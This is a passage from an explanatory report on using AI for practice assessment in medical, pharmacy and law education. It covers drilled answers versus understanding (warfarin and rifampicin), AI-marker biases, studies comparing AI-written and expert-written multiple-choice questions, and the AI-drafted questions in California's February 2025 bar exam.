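A practice score is informative as long as understanding the subject is the main way to earn it. If there are easier ways to raise the score, students who work on the score itself may find them, and their scores can then rise faster than their understanding. Drilling for a typing test does no harm, because typing well is almost the only way to score well, but students may be able to score much higher on a multiple-choice test of clinical reasoning without reasoning much better.

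The pressure should be weaker in formative assessment, because nobody loses a licence over a practice score. But students use these scores to decide, for example, when to stop revising a topic. A student who stops at 90% will stop too early if the score is inflated. Both laws describe tendencies, so they don't imply that a particular student with a high score has been matching answers, and finding that out requires asking the student a different kind of question.

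### Warfarin and the wrong antibiotic

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors monitor its effect with a blood test called the INR (international normalised ratio). A high INR means blood clots slowly and the patient may bleed, while a low INR means the patient is at risk of dangerous clots. Several common antibiotics raise the INR; metronidazole, for example, blocks a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down.

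Suppose a pharmacy student works through fifty practice questions in which a patient on warfarin starts an antibiotic. The expected answer is always that the INR will rise, so the patient needs close monitoring and perhaps a lower dose of warfarin. By the end, the student gets every question right. The student then sees a patient who is starting rifampicin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, and again recommends a lower dose, which is wrong because rifampicin lowers the INR.

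Rifampicin has the opposite effect. It lowers the INR by making the liver produce more of the enzymes that clear warfarin. According to *Rifampin-warfarin interaction in a mitral valve replacement patient*, these include CYP2C9, the main enzyme that breaks down the more potent of warfarin's two forms. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which eight patients who started rifampicin eventually needed a median of 165% more warfarin. The student has cut the dose for a patient who may soon need more than twice the original dose.

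Four changes to the question can help to separate a student who has drilled the rule from one who understands the mechanism.

| Change to the question | New question | Likely answer from the drilled rule | Answer from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed detail | The antibiotic is now rifampicin. What happens to the INR? | It rises. | It falls as the liver clears warfarin faster. |
| No options offered | How would you manage this patient's warfarin? | Monitor the INR and consider a lower dose. | Check the INR often over the coming weeks and raise the dose as it falls. |
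| A request to justify a rejected option | Why not lower the dose as a precaution? | No reason, or a remembered phrase. | The patient will soon have too little warfarin in the blood, and a lower dose would make this worse. |
| A delayed new case | Some weeks later: a patient who is stable on both drugs finishes the rifampicin. What happens next? | Nothing, because the patient is no longer taking an antibiotic. | The INR rises over several weeks, so the dose must come down. |

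One answer is not enough to tell whether a student understands the mechanism. A student may understand liver enzymes well but never have learned how rifampicin affects them. The teacher can check by supplying that fact and asking again. A student who understands the mechanism can then work out that the INR will fall, while one who knows only the rule probably still won't be able to.

A correct answer can also mislead, because a student may have memorised rifampicin as the exception. The delayed case is a good check on this, since a student can know that rifampicin lowers the INR without knowing what happens when treatment stops. *Rifampicin-warfarin interaction leading to macroscopic hematuria* describes a patient whose warfarin had to be increased over three months before the INR was high enough. A week after rifampicin stopped, the INR was still in the right range, but three weeks later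 it was too high and the patient had visible blood in the urine. A student who knows that the liver takes weeks to return to normal would not find the one-week result reassuring.

Asking students to explain their answers can expose errors that a multiple-choice score would miss. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) gives examples of students who chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. But students can memorise explanations too, especially if an AI tool shows the same one after every question. A teacher therefore learns more by asking students to explain their answer to a case the tool's explanation didn't cover.

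### Repeated questions, instant keys and model answers

Students learned to match expected answers from past papers and printed question banks long before they had language models. AI could make the habit more common because it supplies as many questions, keys and model answers as students ask for. The concern about repeated questions and instant keys is based mainly on reasoning about how practice works, not on trials that compare AI tools with older question banks.

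A student who asks a chatbot for twenty questions on warfarin and antibiotics may get the most common interaction twenty times with different patients. If the INR always rises, the student can answer correctly without reading past the word "warfarin". The same model could include questions on rifampicin or on an antibiotic that hardly affects warfarin. A teacher who writes the prompt can ask for these exceptions, but a student who doesn't know they exist is unlikely to.

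Showing students the answer key right after they respond corrects wrong answers, but it also confirms whatever reasoning led to a right one. A physics student who reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning sees that it matches the key and moves on. A tool could catch this by asking students to explain their answers before it shows the key, but it would have to assess the explanations accurately.

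Model answers are a particular problem in law, where a question may have several defensible answers. Kaplan's essay grader compares a student's work with high-scoring essays. German law forbids examiners to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. But Nagl reports that an AI marker of German case solutions, which worked from a single reference solution, disagreed with human markers most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning. A student who loses marks for a sound alternative has a reason to copy the model answer next time. Outside law too, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) argues that giving no marks to a working answer because its text differs from the expected output misrepresents what the student can do.

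An AI marker can also be far too generous. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, Karp and colleagues tested an AI marker on an examination for a public-procurement appeals board. Although the marker had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 marks out of 100. The examining committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with marks between 8 and 37. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens, but a student practising with such a marker could learn to write judgments that look good but get the law wrong.

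Nagl recommends giving marks for the steps of the reasoning, such as stating the legal requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments. Marking only the result encourages guessing and penalises students who defend a different conclusion. Marking the steps should make answer-matching harder, but a student can still memorise the steps of a familiar case.

Checklists create a similar problem in practice interviews. It is fairly easy to tell from a transcript whether a student asked about smoking, but harder to tell whether the student understood why the answer mattered. Nguyen warns of "metric gaming", in which learners work towards whatever the AI measures. For instance, a virtual patient platform may reward students for asking a complete set of diagnostic questions but miss poor empathy. Nguyen's article is a viewpoint and has no data on how often metric gaming happens.

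### Whether AI markers reward length and style

If a marker gives extra marks for length, keywords or fluent writing, students can raise their scores without learning more about the subject. Nagl cites studies in which human markers also gave higher grades to answers that were longer, more legible or had more legal jargon. Researchers can test an AI marker for this by changing an answer's form but not its content and having the AI score it again.

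Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with 545 answers from a test of personal and professional skills, which students take mainly for practice. In one question, two friends leading a group project disagree about deadlines, and the student suggests how they could have planned the project better. The AI marker used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and had been developed with answers from students of medicine, health sciences, business and engineering. The original answers averaged 3.11 on a 1-to-5 scale.

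Padding answers did not help. Adding a sentence that restated the scenario or named the skill under test left the average score almost unchanged, and repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an older type of AI marker, tested by Ravindran and Choi, which gave duplicated answers an extra 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Spelling errors also made little difference until they affected about a third of all characters.

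Stock phrases did slightly better than padding. A sentence promising to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised the average to 3.28, a small gain of 0.16 standard deviations. Some of that gain may be deserved, because respectful behaviour is part of what the test measures. But students could memorise the sentence and add it to any answer.

Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions. Answers about collaboration tended to score very low when paired with a question about another skill, averaging 1.69. They averaged 2.38 when the new question was also about collaboration. The marker penalised both kinds of mismatch heavily, but it still gave some credit for general remarks about collaboration that did not address the situation. A student with nothing specific to say could therefore gain some credit from an all-purpose answer. Both researchers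 work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they studied only the company's own marker.

Style had a larger effect in an experiment by Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). They wrote 60 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. They told two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, to ignore style and mark each answer out of 10. Informal essays lost an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. The changes made little difference in mathematics and programming.

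Part of the loss in essays may be legitimate, because an informal rewrite can weaken an argument in ways that are hard to notice. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested an AI marker on short answers. Paraphrasing the answers had little effect on the marker's accuracy, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it the most. But some of the replacements changed the meaning, so the marker was right to reject those answers.

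Length can also be misleading because longer answers may score higher for covering more of the required points, not for being long. Lin (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using two AI models' answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but one model wrote more than twice as much as the other and their average scores were within one percentage point.

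These markers had a rubric or an official answer to work from. When Lin removed both from a set of twelve questions, scores rose by 7.4 percentage points compared with the full rubric, and the markers agreed less with one another. Restoring only the official answer fixed most of this. Lin used no human markers or student answers, so the study cannot show whether the scores were right. It does suggest that a student who asks a chatbot to mark an essay without supplying a standard should expect a higher and less reliable mark.

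### Feedback after interviews with a robotic patient

The difference between a useful habit and a learned checklist matters for interpreting a study at Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. In *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance*, Borg, Schiött and colleagues (2026) studied 115 medical students during a rheumatology placement in spring 2025. The students worked in pairs or threes on nine virtual patient cases. In five of the cases, they spoke to a robot with a projected, moving face, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the robot's answers.

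After each interview with the robot, 61 of the students received about a page of feedback from an AI system. The system scored the interview transcript against a rubric, then turned the scores into comments on how the students had taken the patient's history. The other 54 students did the same cases without this feedback. Both groups discussed every case in a seminar with a consultant rheumatologist.

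Straight after the last case, each student took an eight-minute OSCE with a person playing a patient with axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. A rheumatologist who did not know the student's group gave a score out of 10.

| Part of the OSCE | Maximum | Average with AI feedback | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the consultation | 3.0 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Generic medical history | 3.5 | 2.46 | 2.03 |
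| Case-specific history | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Diagnosis and management | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Closing the consultation | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.39 | 6.68 |

The group with feedback scored 0.70 points higher before rounding, or 0.74 standard deviations. In that group, 96.7% passed, compared with 79.6% of the others. About three-fifths of the score difference came from the generic history, which covers topics such as past illnesses, medicines, allergies, habits and family history. This was the only part of the OSCE with a statistically significant difference. On questions specific to the patient's condition, the groups scored nearly the same.

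Borg and colleagues did not randomise the students. They allocated them by hospital and alternated the groups from week to week. The groups were similar in age, sex and hospital, but the researchers did not compare the students' interviewing skills beforehand. The OSCE came immediately after practice, so the study also cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

If the feedback did cause the improvement, students may have learned a sound general routine. Doctors need to know about medicines and allergies whatever the complaint, and students under time pressure forget to ask. The routine also carried over from an English-speaking robot to a Swedish-speaking person, so students had learned more than a script for the robot.

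Students may instead have learned which questions earn marks. The AI rubric and the OSCE rubric both emphasised history-taking, and consultant rheumatologists helped to develop both. A list of standard questions is easy to translate into Swedish and recite to any patient. The AI feedback covered rheumatology-specific questions too, but students did not improve on these. This would make sense if they had learned the questions that recur in every interview but not how to reason about what to ask next.

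But the equal scores on case-specific questions may have other explanations. Both groups had already discussed these questions with a rheumatologist, so the feedback may have had little to add. That part of the OSCE was also worth only 1.5 points, of which both groups earned about three-quarters. The scores fit either account, and some students may have learned a routine while others learned a checklist.

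### Checklists that are worth learning

One could reasonably object that this distinction hardly matters, because professional routines are checklists. Surgical teams read out safety checks before an operation because even people who understand every step sometimes forget one. A student who asks every patient about allergies will discover a penicillin allergy even if they aren't thinking about immunology. If AI feedback makes students ask more reliably, patients could benefit.

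This is a good argument for teaching the routine, and for counting the questions when the test is meant to measure whether students remember to ask them. But asking protects a patient only if the student uses the answer. For example, the patient with spinal pain might say, when asked about medicines, that she takes warfarin. Anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen are a usual first treatment for her condition, but taking one with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding. A student who is reciting a checklist may move on to allergies and later recommend naproxen, yet get the same mark for asking as a student who knows why doctors ask about medicines and looks for a safer plan.

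An OSCE could separate these students by giving each patient one answer that should change the plan and varying that answer each time. Examiners would score both whether the student asked for the information and what the student did with it. If students who had received AI feedback also did better on this, the case that their routine is sound would be much stronger.

The distinction also affects what a pass means. In the Stockholm study, students needed 6 points to pass, and opening the consultation and taking a generic history were together worth 6.5. A student with full points on both could pass without earning any points for case-specific questions, diagnosis or management. Borg and colleagues describe the result as better clinical reasoning, particularly in history-taking, but acknowledge that it is not direct evidence of improvement in harder tasks such as weighing possible diagnoses.

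## The quality of practice questions written by AI

Even a student who reasons carefully can learn the wrong thing from a faulty practice question. The answer marked correct may be wrong, two options may both be correct, or the wrong options may be so unlikely that anyone could rule them out. An expert can catch some of these faults by reading the question. Others appear only in test-takers' answers, so examiners calculate a few statistics for each question after a test.

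### How examiners measure an item

Suppose 100 pharmacy students answer the earlier question about the man who developed a cough on ramipril, in a test with 40 other questions. The key is losartan. The table uses invented numbers and sorts the students by their scores on the other 40.

| Option | Top 27 students | Middle 46 | Bottom 27 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losartan (key) | 22 | 31 | 11 | 64 |
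| Lisinopril | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Cough suppressant | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Antibiotic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Item difficulty (p) is the share of students who answer correctly, which here is 64/100 = 0.64. The name is confusing because a higher figure means an easier item.

The discrimination index compares the strongest students with the weakest:

D = (U − L) / n

U and L are the numbers of correct answers in the top and bottom groups, and n is the size of each group. Here D = (22 − 11) / 27 = 0.41. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026) also uses groups of 27%. It rates a D of 0.40 or more as excellent and a D below 0.20 as poor.

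The point-biserial correlation uses every student, not just the two ends. It measures how closely success on the item goes with the score on the rest of the test:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score of the students who got the item right, M₀ is the average score of those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. If those values are 31, 27 and 6, then r = 4/6 × √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.32. Hölzing and colleagues accept an r of 0.20 or more.

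A distractor is considered functioning if at least 5% of students choose it. Lisinopril and the cough suppressant meet this threshold, but the antibiotic does not, so the question effectively has three options instead of four.

Suppose the teacher had marked lisinopril as the key by mistake. The difficulty would be 0.24 and the discrimination index would be (4 − 10) / 27 = −0.22. A negative value means that strong students did worse on the item than weak ones, which often means that the key is wrong or a second answer is also correct.

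All these figures depend on who takes the test. Nearly all final-year students might know about losartan, and the same question would then do little to separate stronger students from weaker ones. The figures also cannot show whether a question favours one group over another of equal ability (differential item functioning).

A practice question can help students learn even if it does not distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. If everyone in a class answers it correctly, it cannot rank them, but they have still had to recall the answer. Poor discrimination therefore harms the validity of scores more than it harms learning, while an incorrect answer key harms both.

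### Paediatrics questions from a free chatbot

*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) used these statistics to compare AI questions with a specialist's. In March 2024 the researchers asked Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot based on GPT-4, for multiple-choice questions on common paediatric topics at the level of a fourth-year medical student. They gave it no reading material. Copilot often repeated itself, so they had it write 120 questions, from which an examiner picked 25 that were accurate, relevant and varied. A consultant paediatrician checked these, and a consultant wrote 25 questions for comparison. In October 2024, 159 fourth-year students at two Australian universities took all 50 as a voluntary online mock examination.

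The AI questions had an average discrimination index of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the consultant's. Of the AI distractors, 47% were chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with 35% of the consultant's (or 32%, based on the study's own count of functioning distractors). All four distractors functioned in 12% of the AI questions and 36% of the consultant's.

The gap between the AI's and the consultant's questions was widest among the worst ones. The five best AI questions had an average discrimination index of 0.44, close to the 0.49 for the consultant's five best. The five worst AI questions averaged −0.07, against 0.11 for the consultant's five worst. None of the consultant's questions had negative discrimination, but three of the AI's did, even though both the examiner and the paediatrician had passed them.

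The comparison questions came from one experienced consultant, which is a demanding standard, and another teacher might have written weaker ones. Students took the test online and could look things up, although a limit of one minute per question made this harder. The researchers' short prompt is close to what a student might type when revising, but an examination board would not use AI this way today. The study is therefore more informative about private revision than about formal examinations.

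### From ninety drafts to twelve questions

Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, put far more work into both the prompt and the review. They used GPT-4o to draft questions for Switzerland's national examination in obstetrics and gynaecology, and refined the prompt until the questions stopped improving. The prompt included an example question and instructions on the case, the options and the plausibility of the distractors. At a workshop, specialists wrote new questions for the same examination.

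| Stage | AI questions | New questions by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 90 | 25 |
| Sent to the review board | 45 | 23 |
| Approved by the board | 23 | 15 |
| Used in the examination | 12 | 14 |

The board, which did not know where each question came from, approved questions amounting to 26% of the AI drafts and 60% of the specialists'. The last drop in the AI column has little to do with quality, because the examination committee had decided to use at most 12 AI questions. Most of the losses came earlier, when the researchers screened the drafts. They rejected 27 for asking too little of candidates, 24 for structural flaws such as accidental clues and implausible distractors, 12 for factual errors, irrelevant content or unclear cases, and 7 for duplicating other questions. Some drafts had more than one of these faults.

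GPT-4o also repeatedly wrote questions on familiar topics. When the researchers asked for questions on neglected areas, it produced few good ones on emergencies or pre-eclampsia and none on sexual medicine.

The committee preferred the best of the approved AI questions, but the twelve it chose were still easier. The 304 candidates answered 84.7% of them correctly, compared with 73.5% for the specialists' new questions and 69.4% for older questions from the examination's bank. Among the 138 candidates nearest the end of their training, six of the eleven AI questions in the ordinary single-answer format had no functioning distractor, compared with two of the specialists' eleven new ones. Discrimination was nevertheless similar. Anschuetz and colleagues suspect that reviewers were quicker to reject complicated or ambiguous drafts, which may have made the AI set easier.

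A student who asks a chatbot for questions gets something like the ninety drafts rather than the final twelve. Nobody has removed the questions with errors, and the student may be the person least able to spot them. Some of the rejected drafts would be harmless, because a question too simple for a specialist examination may suit a beginner.

In *Prompting the Question*, Lopiano, Cohen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring what such a student sees. At a medical school in New Jersey in 2024 and 2025, they asked ChatGPT 4.0 for questions on anatomy and embryology without giving it any course material. Two anatomy teachers checked all the questions and found that 80% of the first 300 were accurate. Most of the rest had more than one correct answer. For example, a question about which embryonic structure forms the bones of the limbs offered "lateral plate mesoderm" and "somatic mesoderm",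 both of which were correct.

Only 7.7% of those 300 questions asked students to apply knowledge instead of recalling it, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to ask for harder questions based on detailed cases. The share that required application rose to 41.0%, but accuracy fell to 70.5%. That is about six faulty questions in a set of twenty, up from four. A student who asks for questions like those in the real examination may therefore get more errors than one who asks for simple recall. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but harder questions are still more likely to have a second defensible answer.

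### Why the comparisons disagree

Other researchers have found smaller differences. Hölzing and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on anaesthesiology lecture slides, past questions and other local material. (They call the model GPT-4 in one part of their paper and GPT-3.5-Turbo in another.) They put its questions into a regular examination for 157 medical students in Würzburg, Germany.

For *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) gave 82 students and 46 doctors in Cologne a mock examination in radiology, radiation oncology and nuclear medicine. For *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) tested 145 second-year medical students in Bonn on neurophysiology in June 2025.

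*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest model covered here, ChatGPT-5.1. Teachers drafted questions with the model and then edited them. Between January and April 2026, 73 doctors in Singapore who were preparing for a family medicine examination answered these questions.

| Subject and model | Number of questions (AI, human) | Answered correctly (AI, human) | Average discrimination (AI, human) |
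|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics, Copilot with GPT-4 | 25, 25 | 66%, 56–59% | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology, GPT-4o | 12, 14 | 84.7%, 73.5% | 0.24, 0.19 (earlier stage); 0.15, 0.15 (later stage) |
| Anaesthesiology, customised OpenAI model | 15, 14 | 79%, 81% | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Imaging, GPT-4o | 24, 24 | 67%, 65% | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Neurophysiology, GPT-4o | 20, 20 | 77%, 48% | 0.29, 0.30 |
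| Family medicine, ChatGPT-5.1 | 30, 30 | 64%, 70% | 0.09, 0.18 |

The paediatrics row shows a range because Knight and colleagues give slightly different figures in different places. Discrimination figures can be compared only within a row, because the paediatrics and anaesthesiology studies report the discrimination index and the others report a correlation.

In anaesthesiology, the AI's questions matched the faculty's, but both sets had a discrimination index well below 0.20, so they did little to separate strong students from weak ones. Hölzing and colleagues dropped one faculty question from the analysis because its discrimination was strongly negative, but kept three AI questions with slightly negative values.

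The imaging study is better evidence that AI questions can be as good as human ones. Both sets distinguished stronger from weaker test-takers reasonably well, and the results vary little enough that a deficit as large as the one in paediatrics is unlikely. But experts had screened the questions for errors, and for two of the 24 topics they rejected both of GPT-4o's first drafts and asked for more. The four experts who rated the questions for teaching quality hardly agreed with one another.

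Sze and colleagues show that AI questions can be difficult. They gave ChatGPT-5.1 the same sample question and writing guidance as the human writers, and doctors scored an average of 19.1 out of 30 on its questions, against 21.1 on the human ones. The AI questions' average discrimination, which measures how well questions separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, was half that of the human questions, although the difference (p = 0.04) missed the study's stricter threshold of 0.025. Six AI questions had negative discrimination, compared with three human ones. Difficulty is not always useful, because a question can be hard due to ambiguity rather than the reasoning it requires, and ambiguity can mislead the best candidates as easily as the worst.

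The AI set was also less reliable, meaning its questions ranked the same people less consistently. On a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency), reliability was 0.38 for the AI questions and 0.60 for the human-written questions. Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 questions like the AI ones to reach 0.70, but only 48 like the human ones. The doctors still rated both sets as equally clear and relevant to their work.

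Klausner and Mark (2026), in *The Use of ChatGPT to Write Assessment Questions*, used about 100 ChatGPT questions, nearly all from version 3.5, in graded pharmacy examinations in Tennessee in 2024 and 2025. In both years, students found them easier than the instructor's questions in the first pharmaceutics course and harder in the second. ChatGPT wrote only about 38% of the questions but nine of the 13 that the instructor later threw out. Another four ChatGPT questions had two acceptable answers, while none of the instructor's did. However, the instructor's questions came from question banks, so earlier classes may already have revealed which ones were faulty.

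Combining the older studies still leaves the quality of AI-written questions uncertain. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies published by November 2024. Only five compared AI questions with human ones, and ten used ChatGPT 3.5. Expert reviewers rated questions from ChatGPT 4 about as relevant and clear as human ones, with distractors of similar quality, but Riehm and colleagues graded the certainty of this evidence as very low. Expert ratings are also a poor substitute for students' answers, because the Australian and Singaporean questions with negative discrimination had all passed expert review.

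The disagreement probably has several causes. Some researchers gave the model course material or sample questions, and some discarded more drafts than others. The human-written questions used for comparison also varied, from one consultant's work to an established question bank. In most of the studies, AI questions that had passed an expert's check distinguished stronger from weaker students about as well as human ones did. None of the studies tested the questions students get without that check.

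### What a faulty question does to a learner

Suppose a chatbot writes a question about what happens to the INR when a patient on warfarin starts rifampicin, and wrongly marks "it rises" as the correct answer. When a student correctly answers that it falls, the chatbot tells them they are wrong and gives a fluent explanation. A confident student may look it up, but a less confident one may give up a correct belief. A question with two correct answers does similar damage if only one is marked correct and the student picks the other.

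Even a question with the right key exposes the student to wrong answers. In a 2005 experiment by Henry Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh, students took a multiple-choice test and later answered questions on the same facts without any options, after a warning not to guess. The earlier test helped them remember correct answers, but they also gave some of its wrong options as answers, and did so more often when the original questions had offered more of them. Psychologists call this the negative suggestion effect. In the ramipril example, a student who chooses lisinopril and never sees the key may become more convinced that lisinopril is a good choice.

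Feedback makes students less likely to learn wrong answers from multiple-choice tests. In a 2008 experiment by Andrew Butler and Roediger, students read passages and took a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test without options, students who had received either kind of feedback gave more correct answers and fewer distractors. An AI tool that shows the key after each question should therefore protect students from most such false beliefs if the key is right, but a wrong key presumably reinforces them.

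Distractors that nobody chooses are less likely to teach students something false, because few students will come to believe, for example, that an antibiotic is the right treatment for a cough caused by ramipril. But these distractors make questions easier, which can lead students to overestimate what they know.

The Bonn study gives an idea of how large the error could be. Students answered 77% of the AI questions correctly and 48% of the lecturer's, although both sets covered the same 20 topics. A student who had practised only on the AI questions would have felt much better prepared than one who had used only the lecturer's. But Laupichler and colleagues did not measure confidence or compare either set with the real examination. The lecturer's questions may have been unusually hard, in which case they would have made students too pessimistic.

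Students are unlikely to correct for this themselves. Those in Bonn rated the AI questions as slightly more relevant to their examination than the lecturer's. When Linde and colleagues asked participants whether a person or GPT-4o had written each question, participants were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Pharmacy students in Klausner and Mark's study were right 53% of the time.

### Whether a model can predict how hard a question is

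A tool could give students questions of the right difficulty if a model could estimate how many people would answer each one correctly. An obvious method is to have several models answer each question and count how many get it wrong. A recent study in Spain gives an idea of how well this would work.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) took the 839 valid questions from the January 2026 entrance examinations for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave each question to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to three of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, using two prompts with each, for twelve attempts per question. They then compared the share of attempts that were correct with the share of human candidates who answered correctly.

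For the 828 questions with complete data, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for the models was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). A correlation of 1 would mean that people and models ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. Questions that were harder for the models tended to be harder for people, but there were many exceptions. A teacher who used the models' results to choose twenty moderately hard questions would end up with quite a few easy ones and some that hardly anyone could answer.

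Part of the problem is that the models answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly in all twelve attempts, so the method could not be used to tell which of those 668 were harder for people. This problem is likely to get worse as models improve.

However, the models' high scores do not fully explain the low correlation between how hard questions were for people and for models. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did but were more able, and the expected correlation was 0.63. The actual correlation was well below that, which suggests that some questions are hard for people and models for different reasons. For instance, the models did worse on questions with images.

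The models in this study answered the questions and did not estimate their difficulty. A model might do better if it were given a description of the students and predicted their results directly, especially if it also had data from earlier classes. Anschuetz and colleagues suggest that automated predictions could help reviewers but should not replace other checks. They add that even experienced reviewers find it hard to judge how difficult a question is. The dependable method is still to try questions on people like those who will take the test, which a student revising alone cannot do.

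### AI questions in the California bar examination

In February 2025, about 4,200 people took a California bar exam that included questions drafted with AI. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, had stopped using the national multiple-choice questions so that candidates could take the exam at home. It hired Kaplan to write new questions and reused others from an exam for first-year law students.

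The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) reports that staff realised only in October 2024 that these questions left gaps in coverage, including on the constitutional limits on police searches. They turned to ACS Ventures, the firm that advised the State Bar on test statistics. According to the State Bar of California's *Petition on Feb 2025 Bar Exam Scoring*, quoted in the Daily Journal's *AI generated exam questions caused disproportionate problems, State Bar says*, staff chose the topics and the number of questions, and ACS Ventures wrote the prompts. The firm used public AI tools, and 29 of its questions appeared in the examination.

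Afterwards, ACS Ventures analysed candidates' answers to all 200 questions. It flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, did little to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones, or had options that almost nobody chose. The table gives its results as reported in the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026).

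| Source of the questions | Number in the examination | Flagged for performance issues | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, using AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 21% |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 15% |
| First-year examination | 54 | 8 (15%) | 11% |

The AI questions were nearly three times as likely as the others to have a performance issue. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only 29 questions, though it could explain the smaller difference in removals. The AI questions were also comparatively easy. ACS Ventures was judging its own work, but that would make it more likely to understate problems than to invent them.

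The figures do not isolate the effect of AI. ACS Ventures wrote its questions late, to fill particular gaps, and its expertise was in statistics, not law. The Daily Journal reported that eight of the ten ACS Ventures questions on criminal justice had performance issues, so the topic or the prompts may have contributed. However, the AI set should have had an advantage, because eleven of the 29 AI questions had already performed well in a trial in November 2024, and a much smaller share of the other questions had been through that trial.

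Review did not catch most of the problems. Panels made up mainly of law school staff and recently licensed lawyers read every question without knowing who had written it. A single expert then reviewed most of the questions, whereas the national examination uses two experts for each of its seven subjects. The State Bar eventually removed 29 questions, drawn from all sources, from scoring. The panels had found fault with 17 of these, and the expert had passed all 25 that he saw in his first review, after making revisions. In a final check twelve days before the examination, he identified six questions that might be legally inaccurate, but the State Bar had already printed the papers.

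The State Bar had only six months to write and check its questions, while the national body may take up to three years. The national body also tries out every question on candidates before counting it toward scores, but the State Bar had tried out only 35 of its 200.

The pass rate was unusually high because the State Bar adjusted the scoring for crashes and other administrative failures, not because of the AI questions. The adjustment raised the rate from about 36% to about 65%. The California Supreme Court accepted the scoring in May 2025. In an order quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025), it said it remained concerned about how the questions were drafted, including the "previously undisclosed use of artificial intelligence".

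The auditor criticised the State Bar for adopting AI without a structured process or the knowledge of its own leaders, but did not object to AI as such. Rules from November 2025 require staff to get approval from the State Bar's board before they use AI to draft bar questions. The committee in charge of the examination has also approved a plan to recruit 21 expert reviewers, three for each subject.

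## AI feedback and what learners do with it

A student who answers a sound practice question incorrectly still has to find out why and correct the mistake. By Sadler's definition, an AI comment counts as feedback only if the student uses it, so evaluations of AI feedback need to examine both the comments and what students do with them.

### What a comment can be about

The education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley distinguished between comments on the task, the process and self-regulation in their 2007 model of feedback, which is the most cited. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) explains that the model also has a fourth level, comments on the learner as a person, which are usually praise. Such praise rarely helps. The other three levels work best in sequence, from the answer to the method and then to self-monitoring, so that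 the student needs less help next time.

In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi pooled earlier experiments and found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. They argued that feedback works less well when it shifts attention from the task to the self. A fair test of AI comments therefore compares them with something simpler, such as showing students the right answer, and allows for the possibility that the comments lower performance.

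### One exchange about a price tag

Suppose a first-year law student in England practises on this problem. A shop displays a coat with a £50 price tag. At the till, the cashier notices that the tag should read £150 and refuses to sell the coat for £50. The student answers that the shop must sell, because the tag was an offer and the customer accepted it by picking up the coat. This is wrong because displaying goods normally just invites customers to make an offer, which the shop can refuse.

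A useful reply would tell the student that the conclusion is wrong and ask what would happen if the customer changed their mind and hung the coat back up. By the student's reasoning, the customer would already have to pay for it. Once the student sees the problem, the tool could suggest that next time, before calling something an offer, they ask who would be bound if everyone who saw it accepted.

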